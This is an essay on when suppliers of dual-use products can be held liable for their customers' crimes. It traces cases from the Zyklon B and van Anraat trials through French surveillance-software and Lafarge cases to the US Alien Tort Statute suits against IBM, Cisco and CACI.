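Courts have convicted other suppliers of helping their customers commit crimes. Bruno Tesch arranged sales of an insecticide that the SS used to murder people at Auschwitz, and Frans van Anraat sold Iraq an industrial chemical that it turned into mustard gas. Neither man harmed anyone directly, and both products had ordinary uses. Prosecutors have had much less success against firms that sell surveillance software, the product here that most resembles cloud computing.

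### Three men from a pest-control firm

Tesch owned Tesch & Stabenow in Hamburg. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's report on his trial, *The Zyklon B Case*, describes a business that took orders for the gas, sent technicians to fumigate buildings, and taught soldiers and SS men to use it. Zyklon B was almost pure prussic acid, and its main wartime use was killing lice. In a sworn declaration, which Britain's National Archives has published as *Statement at the trial of Bruno Tesch*, Tesch said his firm had the sole right to supply it east of the Elbe. That territory included Auschwitz. The manufacturer sent the gas straight to the customer, so the firm's part in a delivery was taking the order.

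A British military court tried Tesch, his deputy Karl Weinbacher and the technician Joachim Drosihn over eight days in March 1946. They were charged with supplying gas used to exterminate Allied nationals, "well knowing that the said gas was to be so used". The judge advocate, the court's legal adviser, told the officers on the bench that they had to be sure of three facts: that Zyklon B had killed Allied nationals, that Tesch's firm had supplied it, and that the accused knew what it was for. He did not ask them to decide whether the accused wanted the deaths.

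The best evidence of Tesch's knowledge came from his own office staff, whose accounts he denied. Emil Sehm, a former bookkeeper, said that in autumn 1942 he had read one of the reports Tesch dictated after business trips. According to the report, army leaders had told Tesch that burying growing numbers of Jews after shootings was unhygienic and that they proposed to use prussic acid instead. Tesch suggested releasing the gas in a closed room, as his firm did with vermin, and undertook to train the SS men. Sehm made a note of this and burned it the next day on a friend's advice. One stenographer remembered a travel report which said that Zyklon B could kill people as well as vermin. Another said Tesch had told her in about June 1942 that it was being used on people, and that he seemed as shocked as she was.

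The prosecutor admitted that Tesch had little direct access to information about how the SS used the gas, because the SS worked in secret. The judge advocate thought the real strength of the case was the general proposition that a man like Tesch must have known every detail of his business. Auschwitz was the firm's second-largest customer in 1942 and 1943, and the prosecution said deliveries there were nearly two tons a month by early 1944.

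Weinbacher's lawyer argued that killing people takes much less gas than killing insects, so the murder of a million people would hardly have shown up in the sales figures. He was right about the chemistry, which means the figures alone could not have revealed the crime. Sehm and the stenographers supplied the missing evidence, but it concerned Tesch, not Weinbacher.

No witness or document showed directly that Weinbacher knew about the killings, so the court had to infer it from his job. He ran the firm while Tesch was travelling, up to 200 days a year, had full legal power to act for it, and could see its books and travel reports. He also earned a commission on profits. Weinbacher said that he had read only some of the reports and none about killing Jews. The court convicted him without giving reasons. This is the least comfortable verdict of the three, because the same evidence would have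 existed against a deputy who had not read the incriminating reports.

Drosihn, a zoologist, was the firm's senior gassing technician. He had inspected delousing chambers at Sachsenhausen and Ravensbrück, and said he had told Tesch of seeing things in the camps that were contrary to human dignity. But he had no say in sales, and the judge advocate told the court that if Drosihn could neither influence nor prevent the transfer of gas to Auschwitz, he was not guilty, whatever he knew. The court acquitted him.

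That direction also answers Weinbacher's lawyer, who complained that nobody had charged the clerks who said they had known. A bookkeeper who learns of a crime and keeps quiet has not supplied anything, whereas Weinbacher could have refused to fill an order.

The defence raised arguments that technology suppliers still use. Tesch's lawyer said that selling a material with legitimate uses was not a war crime unless the seller necessarily intended it for killing. He suggested that other firms might have supplied Auschwitz. After the verdict, he argued that the SS had put Tesch under enormous pressure and would have achieved its aims without him. The court sentenced both men to death, and the British hanged them.

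### Thiodiglycol for Iraq

Thiodiglycol is an ingredient in dyes and inks, and can be converted into mustard gas in one chemical step. Van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, supplied Saddam Hussein's government with at least 1,160 tons of thiodiglycol between 1980 and 1988, according to Disarmament Insight (2009). Iraq used mustard gas against Iranian forces and its own Kurdish population.

In December 2005 a court in The Hague sentenced van Anraat to 15 years for complicity in war crimes and ordered him to compensate victims who had joined the case. The appeal court raised the sentence to 17 years in May 2007. Its judges said he had been "driven by naked greed", as Opinio Juris' *Dutch Court Concludes Anfal Campaign Wasn't Genocide* (2007) reported. The conviction covered gas attacks on Kurds at Halabja and elsewhere, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands*.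 Under Dutch law the judges had to find that he had intentionally provided the opportunity and means for the attacks, but not that he wanted them to happen.

The Dutch Supreme Court upheld van Anraat's conviction in June 2009 but took six months off his sentence because the case had lasted so long. JURIST's *Netherlands high court upholds conviction of Saddam chemical weapons supplier* (2009) reports that it weighed heavily against him that he remained Iraq's sole supplier after the attack on Halabja killed 5,000 people in 1988. The later deliveries could not have contributed to that attack, but they were evidence of his state of mind, because a seller who had been deceived about the earlier shipments would have had every reason to stop. If a supplier keeps selling after the first credible report of an abuse, the new sales can therefore count both as further help and as a sign of what it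 had been willing to accept before.

Prosecutors also accused van Anraat of complicity in genocide, but both courts acquitted him of that charge. The trial judges found no proof that he knew the chemical would be used to destroy the Kurdish population, according to the International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*. Opinio Juris, by contrast, interpreted the appeal ruling as rejecting the claim that the Iraqi campaign was genocide at all. On either account, the charge failed on the question of Iraq's purpose.

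Genocide requires that the killers intend to destroy a group as such, and an accomplice must know of that intent. Using mustard gas in war is a crime whatever the purpose. The European Court of Human Rights rejected van Anraat's later complaint and found that such use was already a crime under customary international law (the unwritten law that binds all states) when he was selling to Iraq, according to the International Crimes Database. So once van Anraat knew what Iraq was making, he knew nearly everything the war crimes charge required. He could have known all of that without knowing the plan behind a particular campaign.

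### Knowledge, direction and purpose

The Hamburg court's test, which required knowledge of the crime but no wish for it, became international law largely through a case that did not involve business. Anto Furundžija, a Bosnian Croat commander, questioned a prisoner while another soldier raped her. In 1998 the Yugoslavia tribunal convicted him of aiding and abetting. Its judges reviewed the trials that followed the Second World War and adopted the knowledge standard. They relied partly on the Zyklon B trial, noting that nobody there had tried to prove that the accused wanted to help kill prisoners. Tesch's aim had been to sell insecticide, which was lawful in itself. The judges added that a helper need not know the exact crime if he knows that one of several crimes will probably be committed and one of them is.

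Fifteen years later the same tribunal nearly ruled out convicting suppliers this way. Momčilo Perišić, chief of staff of the Yugoslav army, had sent weapons, ammunition and officers to the Bosnian Serb army, which besieged Sarajevo and carried out the Srebrenica massacre. The trial judges sentenced him to 27 years in prison, but the appeal judges acquitted him in February 2013. They reasoned that the Bosnian Serb army was fighting a war and not everything it did was criminal, so aid to its general war effort could have gone to lawful fighting. They required proof that a helper far from the scene had "specifically directed" his aid to the crimes.

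This rule would suit a general-purpose supplier well. The argument for it is that nearly every army commits some crimes, so without such a limit anyone who arms an ally could become a war criminal just by learning of those crimes from the news. The argument against it is that it clears a helper whose aid also had lawful uses, even if he knew that a large part of it would go to massacres. It also comes close to requiring a criminal purpose, though it is presented as a test of only the act of helping.

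Other judges rejected the requirement of specific direction within a year. Charles Taylor, as president of Liberia, had supplied arms and other support to rebels in Sierra Leone who killed, raped and mutilated civilians. In September 2013 the Sierra Leone tribunal's appeal judges upheld his 50-year sentence and found no such requirement in customary law. His case was also easier on the facts, because terror against civilians was part of how the rebels fought, so arms that helped them fight also helped them commit crimes. In January 2014 a different panel of appeal judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal, deciding the case of Nebojša Šainović and other Serbian officials over crimes in Kosovo, said that Perišić's judges had been wrong to require specific direction. The tribunal refused prosecutors' request to reopen the Perišić case, so his acquittal stands.

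The International Criminal Court applies its own treaty, the Rome Statute. Article 25(3)(c) contains a purpose requirement and expressly covers providing the means for a crime. In a 2016 case about bribed witnesses, trial judges held that knowledge is not enough to meet this requirement and that the helper must mean to make the crime easier. The court has not had to decide whether a seller who knows about the crime but wants only the fee meets that test.

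A supplier can also be liable under Article 25(3)(d), which applies when a group acting with a common purpose commits the crime. Someone who intentionally contributes is liable if he either aims to further the group's criminal purpose or knows that the group intends the crime. Judges used the second alternative in 2014 to convict Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader who had helped secure weapons for an attack on the village of Bogoro. When the court considered charges against Callixte Mbarushimana, a Rwandan rebel official, in 2011, the judges required a significant contribution because they feared that without a threshold the rule would cover every landlord, grocer and utility company that served a criminal group.

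The outcome for the Hamburg defendants depends heavily on which of these rules is applied. The table shows the result under each rule if the prosecution's account of what the two men knew is true.

| Rule | What the prosecutor must show beyond substantial help | Tesch, who offered to train the killers | Weinbacher, who handled orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furundžija, Taylor, Šainović | Knowledge that the help assists the crime | Guilty | Guilty |
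| Perišić | Knowledge, and aid specifically directed to the crime | Probably guilty, because of the training | Doubtful: most of the gas killed lice |
| Article 25(3)(c) | A purpose of facilitating the crime | Probably guilty | Doubtful: he wanted his commission |
| Article 25(3)(d), second alternative | Intentional, significant contribution, knowing that the group intends the crime (substantial help not needed) | Guilty | Guilty |

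### Surveillance software in French courts

National courts apply their own rules on accomplices, and France has become the main place for cases against surveillance companies. A French company can be a criminal defendant. In serious cases, an investigating judge gathers the evidence and may charge a suspect provisionally, before anyone decides whether to hold a trial. A provisional charge does not establish guilt, and judges can drop it.

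Two human rights groups, the international federation FIDH and its French member, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, brought the complaints that started these cases. Their July 2012 complaint against Qosmos, a maker of software components, alleged that its technology had helped the Syrian government monitor, arrest and torture dissidents. Qosmos replied that it had never had a contract with that government, and filed a defamation complaint. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Qosmos lawsuit (re Syria)*, the investigating judge dismissed the case on 31 December 2020 because there was not enough evidence that the equipment, which was defective, had led to torture. Even a supplier that intends to help a police state has not aided a crime unless its product helped someone commit one.

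In 2007 Amesys contracted with Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya to supply EAGLE, a system that intercepted communications and analysed the data. In 2012 the Paris prosecutor thought there were insufficient grounds to investigate, but an investigating judge went ahead. Six Libyan victims eventually joined the case. In March 2016 dozens of documents from Gaddafi's security services came to light. They reportedly showed that the services used the technology extensively to track, arrest and torture opponents.

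TRIAL International's *Universal Jurisdiction Annual Review 2026* (2026) describes the case against Amesys since 2021, when the judges charged the company, two executives and two employees with complicity in torture. In November 2022 the appeal court upheld the charges against the company and the executives and annulled those against the employees. The judges thought the investigation didn't need an expert to establish what EAGLE could technically do, but both the defence and the prosecutor appealed, and the appeal court ordered some of the further work they wanted. The expert reported in March 2025, some 18 years after the contract, and the judges closed their investigation that September. By the spring of 2026 they had not decided whether to send Amesys to trial.

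The third case grew out of the second. In July 2017 the magazine Télérama reported that Amesys had changed its name and shareholders in order to sell to the Egyptian government of Abdel Fattah el-Sisi. That November, FIDH and the Ligue filed a complaint against the renamed business, Nexa Technologies, for complicity in torture and enforced disappearances. Investigating judges charged Nexa's head, Olivier Bohbot, and two other executives in 2021, and SecurityWeek reported that the judges were also looking at sales to Saudi Arabia. They charged the company itself later that year, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. No trial has followed. The 2011 Libyan complaint counts against the sellers, because anyone who had worked at Amesys and went on to sell similar tools to Egypt knew at least what the first customer was accused of.

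### Lafarge and the 2021 ruling on knowledge

The most important French ruling for suppliers concerns Lafarge, a French multinational that owned 98.7% of a company running a cement plant at Jalabiya in northern Syria. When other French companies left in 2012, Lafarge evacuated its foreign staff and kept the plant going with Syrian workers. In 2013 and 2014 it paid armed groups, including Islamic State and the al-Nusra Front, to let lorries, raw materials and employees through.

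Investigating judges charged Lafarge with complicity in crimes against humanity in 2018. The Paris appeal court dismissed that charge the next year, because the payments had an economic purpose and Lafarge had not intended to take part in such crimes. On 7 September 2021 France's highest court, the Cour de cassation, overturned the dismissal. It held that paying millions of dollars to an organisation while knowing of its criminal nature was enough for the mental side of complicity. Lafarge did not have to share the organisation's aims, and its commercial motive made no difference.

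The Cour de cassation went this far because most of the people whose help makes such crimes possible have some ordinary reason for helping, and would escape liability if complicity required them to support the killers' plan. This is the strongest argument against the purpose standard, and it would apply just as well to a company that rents out servers. But the ruling only allowed the charge to stand. The same court upheld the charge again in January 2024, and investigators are still working on the case. An August 2026 list of Syria cases by the UN body that collects evidence of crimes there, IIIM (2026), gives that decision as the latest step in the case.

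In a separate case on the same payments, which moved faster, the Paris Criminal Court convicted Lafarge on 13 April 2026 of financing terrorism and breaching sanctions. Justice Info's *Tough verdict against cement group Lafarge* (2026) reports that the judges put the payments at nearly 5.6 million euros. They fined the company 1.125 million euros, the maximum for financing terrorism, and fined Lafarge and four former executives jointly a further 4.57 million euros for the sanctions offences. Bruno Lafont, the former chief executive, received six years in prison and his deputy Christian Herrault five. Both went to jail straight from the hearing.

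According to Justice Rapid Response's *French Cement-Maker Lafarge Found Guilty of Financing Terrorism in Syria*, the defendants had argued that they did not know of the groups' terrorist activities and that the groups had extorted the money. The presiding judge said that nobody could have been unaware of Islamic State's atrocities. She rejected the extortion claim because Lafarge could have closed the plant and because its payments bought benefits, including cleared roads and protection from Turkish competitors. Several defendants said they would appeal, and the verdict is not final (Global Cement, 2026).

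The two cases moved at different speeds partly because the crimes are different. Financing terrorism means giving money knowing that the recipient intends to use it for terrorism, and it is a crime even if no attack follows. To prove complicity in crimes against humanity, prosecutors must show that the crimes took place and that the help was connected to them. In the United States, Lafarge had already pleaded guilty in 2022 to conspiring to provide material support to terrorist organisations, and agreed to pay $778 million. A company that sells to a government's own armed forces will rarely be charged with financing terrorism or material support, because those laws mainly cover groups that governments have listed as terrorists, so the remaining charge is complicity, which is harder to prove.

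### Why these suppliers were easier to convict

Dual use did not protect Tesch or van Anraat from conviction, so it alone cannot protect a general-purpose vendor. But prosecutors had much less to prove about their products. Mustard gas has no lawful use in war. With Zyklon B, the prosecution had to show what the customer was doing, and it could call people who had read or heard about it inside the firm. The link between poison gas and a death by gassing needs no explanation. An army can use a database in the same week for wages, for lawful targets and for finding people to torture, and a prosecutor has to prove the last use separately.

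The two sellers also had no real competitors for what they supplied. Tesch's firm held the agency for the region, and van Anraat was Iraq's only remaining source. It is much easier to convince a court that help was substantial when nobody else was giving it. This may be harder to show against cloud companies, which often share a customer with their rivals.

The customer also matters. The SS camp system and Islamic State were so thoroughly criminal that almost any substantial help to them was help with crime. A state's army usually also does many lawful things, which is why the judges acquitted Perišić. Even under the rule that replaced theirs, a supplier to such an army can plausibly say it believed its service was used for lawful activities, at least until someone tells it otherwise.

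The size of the company also matters. Tesch & Stabenow was small enough for a court to believe that the owner knew everything, and the court inferred the same about his deputy, who was hanged. In a company with tens of thousands of employees, the salesman knows the customer, an engineer knows the system, and a lawyer reads the complaints. A prosecutor may have to find one person who knew enough and could also have stopped the sale. The Hamburg court acquitted Drosihn because he apparently could not have stopped the sales.

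All of the convictions came after the buyer had lost power or territory. British investigators could question Tesch's staff because Germany had surrendered, and van Anraat was tried after Saddam Hussein fell. The Libyan documents surfaced years after Gaddafi's death, whereas Bashar al-Assad still ruled Syria when the judge dismissed the Qosmos case. This timing suggests a further difficulty, since a customer still in power can keep its interrogation files closed. A cloud supplier's billing records may contain some of the missing evidence, but chemical dealers had no record of what happened to a drum of thiodiglycol after it reached Iraq.

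## Civil suits in US courts: IBM in South Africa and Cisco in China

Victims can sue a supplier for compensation without waiting for a prosecutor to bring a case. For about three decades the most promising place to sue was a US federal court, where foreigners used the Alien Tort Statute against companies that had allegedly helped governments abuse them. Two of these suits were about computer systems. Black South Africans sued IBM over apartheid identity records, and members of Falun Gong, a religious movement outlawed in China, sued Cisco over China's internet surveillance. Both groups lost their claims under the statute before any court had examined the evidence.

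### How a law about diplomats reached companies

Congress passed the Alien Tort Statute in 1789, partly in response to a 1784 assault on a French diplomat in Philadelphia that no national court could deal with at the time. The statute covers only torts, meaning wrongs for which the victim can seek compensation. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), it then did virtually nothing for almost 200 years.

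That changed in 1980, when the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, allowed a Paraguayan father to sue the police official he accused of torturing his son to death. Other victims followed, mostly suing officials and commanders. Companies became possible targets in the 1990s. In a 1995 case against the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić, the Second Circuit held that private people as well as states can break international law by committing crimes such as genocide. Two years later, a trial judge in California let villagers from Myanmar sue the oil company Unocal over allegations that soldiers guarding its pipeline had forced them to work. Unocal settled in 2005. Companies rarely torture or enslave anyone themselves, so most suits against them depended on the claim that they had aided and abetted the abuse.

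The statute gave courts jurisdiction, the power to hear a type of case, but it did not create a cause of action, the legal rule that entitles a particular person to a remedy. The Supreme Court first dealt with this in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), a suit by a Mexican doctor whom hired men had abducted for the US Drug Enforcement Administration. The justices agreed that the statute gave only jurisdiction. But a majority thought the Congress of 1789 had expected judges to hear some claims without further legislation, so judges could still recognise a few new causes of action if each passed a two-step test.

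- **Definiteness.** The plaintiff had to rely on a rule of international law about as clear and as widely accepted as the three offences that lawyers recognised in the eighteenth century: piracy, violating the rights of ambassadors, and breaking a safe conduct (an official promise of safe passage).
- **Prudence.** The judge then had to decide whether it was wise to allow the claim when Congress had not, bearing in mind the effect on foreign relations.

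In Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain, the claim brought by Humberto Alvarez-Machain, a Mexican doctor, failed the definiteness requirement because the rule he proposed would have let people sue in US courts over any unauthorised arrest anywhere in the world. A torture claim would meet that requirement easily, since every state accepts the ban on torture. The court would then consider whether allowing the suit was prudent, taking into account which government did the torturing and what American diplomats thought of the suit.

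Later rulings narrowed the statute further. In 2013, in a case about Shell's conduct in Nigeria, the Supreme Court held that it does not cover violations abroad. In 2018 the Court excluded foreign companies, and in 2021, in a case about child slavery on cocoa farms, it held that ordinary decision-making at an American headquarters does not make a claim domestic. After that, practically the only companies still exposed to liability were American ones that had done the harmful work, such as designing the product, in the United States. Plaintiffs had filed only about 300 suits under the statute by 2022, and 52 had succeeded, according to a study cited in Justice Sonia Sotomayor's Cisco opinion. Some companies paid millions of dollars to settle.

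### IBM and the identity books

Under apartheid, the South African government classified everyone by race. It assigned black people to territories called Bantustans, declared some of these independent, and stopped treating their supposed citizens as South African. The government enforced this system through identity documents, which determined where a black person could live, work and travel.

The victims' lawyers, Hoffman, Hausfeld and colleagues (2015), allege in *Brief and Special Appendix for Plaintiffs-Appellants* that IBM bid unsuccessfully in 1965 for a contract to produce identity documents for black South Africans. They say it did win a contract for the computers and software that stored a large part of the national identity system, including the records behind the "book of life", the identity document for people the state did not classify as black. They also allege that by 1978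 IBM had won a contract from Bophuthatswana, a Bantustan for Tswana people that became nominally independent in 1977. IBM allegedly built a machine and a program to produce Bophuthatswana's new identity book, trained the officials who used them and repaired faults.

The book-of-life contract shows that administrative work can support an abuse even when it does not involve the main victims, because a state that sorts people by race needs records of every race. Bophuthatswana's identity book contributed much more directly to the harm. It replaced the holder's South African identity book, so issuing it was part of taking away that person's nationality.

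Hoffman and colleagues also use IBM's own statements against it. At the company's annual meeting in 1977, its chairman, Frank Cary, said IBM had investigated every report that its computers might be used for repression and had found no such use. At the same meeting IBM acknowledged that its machines stored data on white, Asian and "coloured" South Africans. In 1982 it told the State Department that the interior ministry ran the national identity system on IBM machines. IBM called such uses "administration", which is accurate but hardly a defence, because apartheid was largely an administrative system.

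The South African litigation began in about 2002 as more than a dozen suits against dozens of companies. A trial judge dismissed them in 2004, but the Second Circuit revived them in 2007, ruling that victims could sue for aiding and abetting. Scheindlin (2009), in *Ntsebeza v. Daimler*, let the claims against IBM go forward because its equipment had allegedly produced the records the government needed to strip people of their nationality. After the Supreme Court's 2013 ruling on conduct abroad, the plaintiffs rewrote their complaints to focus on IBM's work in the United States, but Scheindlin concluded in 2014 that the claims could not succeed under Second Circuit precedent.

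On 27 July 2015 three Second Circuit judges agreed with her in *Balintulo v. Ford Motor Co*. Cabranes (2015) wrote the opinion and dealt with IBM's alleged acts separately.

| What the plaintiffs alleged | Why the judges rejected it |
|---|---|
| IBM staff trained South African officials to make identity documents | IBM's South African subsidiary did the training, in South Africa |
| IBM bid for the contract to make identity documents for black South Africans | IBM lost the bid, and trying to win a contract does not break international law |
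| IBM developed the Bophuthatswana identity system in the United States | The plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged that IBM meant to assist the abuse |

The purpose standard was therefore only part of the reason the South Africans lost. Formally, the whole decision concerned the statute's territorial reach, and the purpose standard settled just one of the three claims against IBM, though it was the strongest. The judges accepted that designing the Bophuthatswana system in the United States tied that claim closely enough to the country, and that identity documents were essential to racial separation. But they said the complaint showed at most that IBM knew its work might help the government carry out apartheid. In their view, the plaintiffs could not plausibly claim that IBM, in developing a system "to collect innocuous population data", had the purpose of taking away black people's nationality.

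This is the least convincing passage in the opinion. Population data may be innocuous, but IBM had allegedly built a system to produce documents that made people foreigners in the country where they were born. Hoffman and colleagues argued that when a company supplies specialised products to known abusers, we must infer that it wanted the products to work, and they compared IBM with Bruno Tesch, who sold Zyklon B to the SS. The judges' better argument was that a business can want a product to work because it wants to be paid. Whether that answer is sufficient depends on what "purpose" means, which the judges did not explore.

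It also mattered that the case against IBM never went to trial. A defendant in a US civil suit can ask for dismissal at the outset. The judge must then assume that the plaintiffs' specific factual allegations are true and decide whether they would establish liability. Bare assertions about what the company intended do not count. But the best evidence of a company's intentions is usually in its own files, which plaintiffs normally cannot demand unless the judge refuses to dismiss the case. The digital rights group EFF (2015) filed a brief arguing that the South Africans should have another chance, and cited IBM's record in Nazi Germany as a reason to take their claims seriously. *Unrealistic Pleading Standards*, by EFF lawyer Cope (2015), argues that the standard the judges applied was unfairly high. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2016.

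The suit might have failed even if the court had found purpose, because, as Cabranes noted, Second Circuit precedent barred suits against corporations under the statute. Other appeals courts disagreed, including the one that covers California, where Cisco has its headquarters.

### What Falun Gong members alleged about Cisco

Falun Gong grew quickly in China in the 1990s, and in 1999 the Communist Party set out to suppress it. The US State Department has estimated that hundreds of thousands of practitioners have suffered persecution, including torture and confinement in labour camps. Thirteen Chinese nationals and one American citizen, Charles Lee, sued Cisco in California in 2011. They said that Cisco had designed important parts of the Golden Shield, a national surveillance system, and that the police had used it to find them or the relatives they represented.

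The following account of Cisco's work consists of allegations. In *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc*, Berzon (2023) takes them from the complaint, as appeal judges must when reviewing a dismissal.

According to the plaintiffs, Chinese officials wanted to identify individual Falun Gong believers from their internet use but did not have the technology. In 2001 they chose Cisco to submit the high-level design for a national security network, and Cisco went on to win several contracts. Its engineers compiled a library of "signatures", patterns typical of Falun Gong activity online, and the system identified users by comparing internet traffic with these patterns in real time. National, provincial and city police could all search databases of these users' details, with profiles covering home and work addresses, family members, contacts and earlier interrogations. Interrogators allegedly used this information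 in sessions meant to force believers to renounce their faith. Nearly all the plaintiffs alleged that this had happened to them or their relatives, and some described threats against family members.

The plaintiffs said Cisco kept helping after delivery by updating the signatures, maintaining and testing the network, and training police and officers of Office 610, the party body set up to persecute Falun Gong. They also said Cisco's staff in San Jose had done much of the design and support work, which they needed to show because the statute did not cover conduct abroad.

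To show what Cisco knew, the plaintiffs relied heavily on the word *douzheng*, the Chinese Communist Party's term for campaigns against designated enemies. They translated it as "violent struggle" and alleged that it implies persecution and torture. A Cisco presentation allegedly listed the *douzheng* of Falun Gong among the project's key purposes, and company brochures at Chinese trade fairs offered products that would help with it. Shareholders raised concerns about human rights in China through resolutions in seven of the years between 2002 and 2010. The State Department had been documenting the torture of Falun Gong practitioners since 1999.

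Sherman (2026), in *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco's technology helped China persecute Falun Gong*, reported for the Associated Press on documents leaked in 2008, in which Cisco treated the Golden Shield as a sales opportunity and quoted a Chinese official who called Falun Gong an "evil cult". In a presentation from the same year, Cisco said its products could identify more than 90% of Falun Gong material on the web. These documents, which come from outside the lawsuit, are good evidence that people at Cisco knew whom the customer was targeting. They do not show that Cisco's software led the police to a particular person, which the plaintiffs would have had to prove at trial.

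Cisco's lawyer, Kathleen Sullivan, told the appeal judges that the case was about exporting technology that US trade policy expressly allowed. "We make switchers and routers. We don't sell instruments of torture," she said, according to the Daily Journal. American export rules required licences for police equipment such as batons, whips and shields, and Congress suspended these licences for China after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. The rules did not cover networking equipment. Cisco took this omission as a decision to permit its sales, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that a product's absence from the rules cannot excuse every use a seller designs it for.

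### Knowledge is enough, for a time

The trial judge, Edward Davila, dismissed the suit in 2014. He ruled that the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged aiding and abetting or shown a sufficient connection with the United States. He also rejected Lee's separate claim against two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act, a 1991 law that lets victims of torture, including Americans, sue the individuals responsible. The plaintiffs appealed, and on 7 July 2023 the Ninth Circuit revived most of the case.

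Berzon first thought that Cisco's alleged help had a substantial effect, because the system allegedly made it possible to find people whom the police could not have found otherwise, and China could not build such a system itself at the time. Cisco objected that the police could use its products lawfully. She answered that a product's effect in the actual case matters more than its nature in the abstract, so its lawful uses do not make the help with the crimes any less substantial.

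Berzon then rejected the purpose standard that had defeated the South Africans. She followed the criminal tribunals, nearly all of which require only knowledge, rather than the International Criminal Court's treaty, which uses the word "purpose". She pointed out that the treaty, by its own terms, does not limit international law outside that court, and that its wording was a compromise among the negotiating states. The treaty also leaves "purpose" undefined. The word might mean a helper's only aim, his main aim, or going ahead when he knows what will normally follow.

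In a footnote that may matter more to suppliers than the choice of standard, Berzon wrote that the plaintiffs would probably have met the purpose standard too. Cisco had allegedly won its contracts by tailoring its software, training and sales pitches to the party's goal of suppressing Falun Gong, and so had supported the persecution and profited from it. The same reasoning seems to cover IBM, which won the Bophuthatswana contract by agreeing to build the territory's identity book. The evidence against Cisco was stronger, because in some documents it seemed to adopt the customer's language, but the opposite outcomes also reflect the two courts' different ideas of purpose. On Berzon's reading, a supplier that customises a product for an abusive task has little protection even under the stricter rule.

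One of the three judges, Morgan Christen, agreed with much of this but would have stopped the main claims against Cisco because she thought they could damage already tense relations with China. To hold Cisco liable, an American court would have to find that the Chinese Communist Party and the Ministry of Public Security had broken international law. The Ninth Circuit refused Cisco's request for a larger panel to reconsider the case, with six judges dissenting.

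### The Supreme Court shuts the door

In briefs listed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*, a coalition of business groups urged the Supreme Court to take the case and rule out claims for aiding and abetting. The US government also sided with Cisco. The Court could have ruled out only those claims, but on 23 June 2026 it held, by six votes to three, that judges may not create any new cause of action under the Alien Tort Statute.

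Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion starts from the point that the statute grants only jurisdiction, then gives two reasons why judges should not create rights to sue themselves. First, suits about international law inevitably affect foreign policy, even when the defendant is American, because the court has to examine what a foreign government did. Second, deciding who may sue for what is a job for Congress, which has the constitutional power to define and punish offences against international law.

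In *Sosa*, the Court had treated both concerns as grounds for caution. Barrett argued that its later cases had turned them into a complete bar. Under those cases, judges must refuse to create a cause of action if there is even one sound reason to think Congress might not want it, and in her view there always is one in this field. She gave the Torture Victim Protection Act as another reason to refuse, since Congress had already provided its own remedy. She wrote that no one would lose anything they had relied on, because the Supreme Court had "not once" created such a claim since 2004. The Court in *Sosa* had expected a narrow class of claims to qualify, but Barrett called that class "a null set".

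Justice Barrett declined to reconsider the three eighteenth-century offences, so they seem to survive. If victims cannot sue a torturer under the Alien Tort Statute for breaking international law, they cannot use it to sue a supplier for helping him.

The Court also ruled out Lee's claim against the Cisco executives. The 1991 act makes anyone who "subjects" a person to torture liable. Barrett read this as covering those who cause the torture, such as an officer who orders it, but not everyone who assists. Justices Ketanji Brown Jackson and Elena Kagan, who dissented on the Alien Tort Statute, agreed with that result, so only Sotomayor thought the act reaches accomplices.

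Sotomayor, dissenting, argued that the case should have passed both steps of *Sosa*. Cisco had not disputed that international law clearly forbids torture and the other alleged abuses, or that it makes accomplices liable. On foreign policy, she pointed out that Congress and successive administrations had publicly condemned the persecution of Falun Gong, and that the US government had imposed sanctions on Chinese officials for human rights violations. China was not a party and had not objected to the suit, although it had objected in an earlier case. She wanted judges to weigh foreign policy concerns case by case instead of assuming that every suit would cause harm.

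Her strongest point is that the statute's text also does not let anyone sue over piracy or attacks on ambassadors, two of the three old offences. If courts can hear those claims without an act of Congress, it is hard to see why they cannot hear one for torture. She adds that in 1792 Thomas Jefferson, as secretary of state, and the attorney general both thought the statute covered Americans who had abducted slaves from Spanish Florida and French Haiti, an offence outside the three. Barrett replied that eighteenth-century lawyers believed judges discovered such claims rather than invented them. That explains why judges once heard them, but not why the list should be frozen now that every state condemns torture as firmly as it once condemned piracy.

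The majority has a stronger argument on foreign relations than Sotomayor acknowledges. The State Department can choose when to condemn China, but diplomats cannot postpone a judge's ruling on damages that condemns it. Still, this is a reason to give the government's objections great weight in a particular case, which *Sosa* already allowed judges to do.

The Court reversed the Ninth Circuit because of the division of power between American judges and Congress. It did not choose between the knowledge and purpose standards or examine Berzon's account of international law. It also did not decide whether Cisco helped anyone commit torture. Fifteen years after the suit began, there had been no trial, and the judges at each level had considered only what would follow if the allegations were true. So neither the 2023 decision nor this ruling established whether Cisco did what it was accused of.

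### The Abu Ghraib verdict

Because of the ruling, other victims soon lost an award they had already won. CACI Premier Technology, an American contractor, supplied interrogators to the US military at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq in 2003. Three former detainees sued in 2008, accusing CACI's staff of conspiring with soldiers to abuse them. The case survived repeated appeals, despite defences that only contractors to the US military can raise. In 2024 a jury found CACI liable for conspiracy to commit torture and cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, and awarded each man $14 million, or $42 million in all. The Fourth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Virginia, upheld the verdict in March 2026, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026).

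Three weeks after the Cisco decision, CACI (2026) argued in a brief that the courts never had jurisdiction over the claims. The detainees replied that their claims were close enough to piracy to survive. They said CACI, like a pirate, had pursued profit through cruelty and without any government's authority. They added that no other country's courts could hear claims against it, because Iraq was under American occupation. The appeal judges had called the defendants "modern-day pirates" in March.

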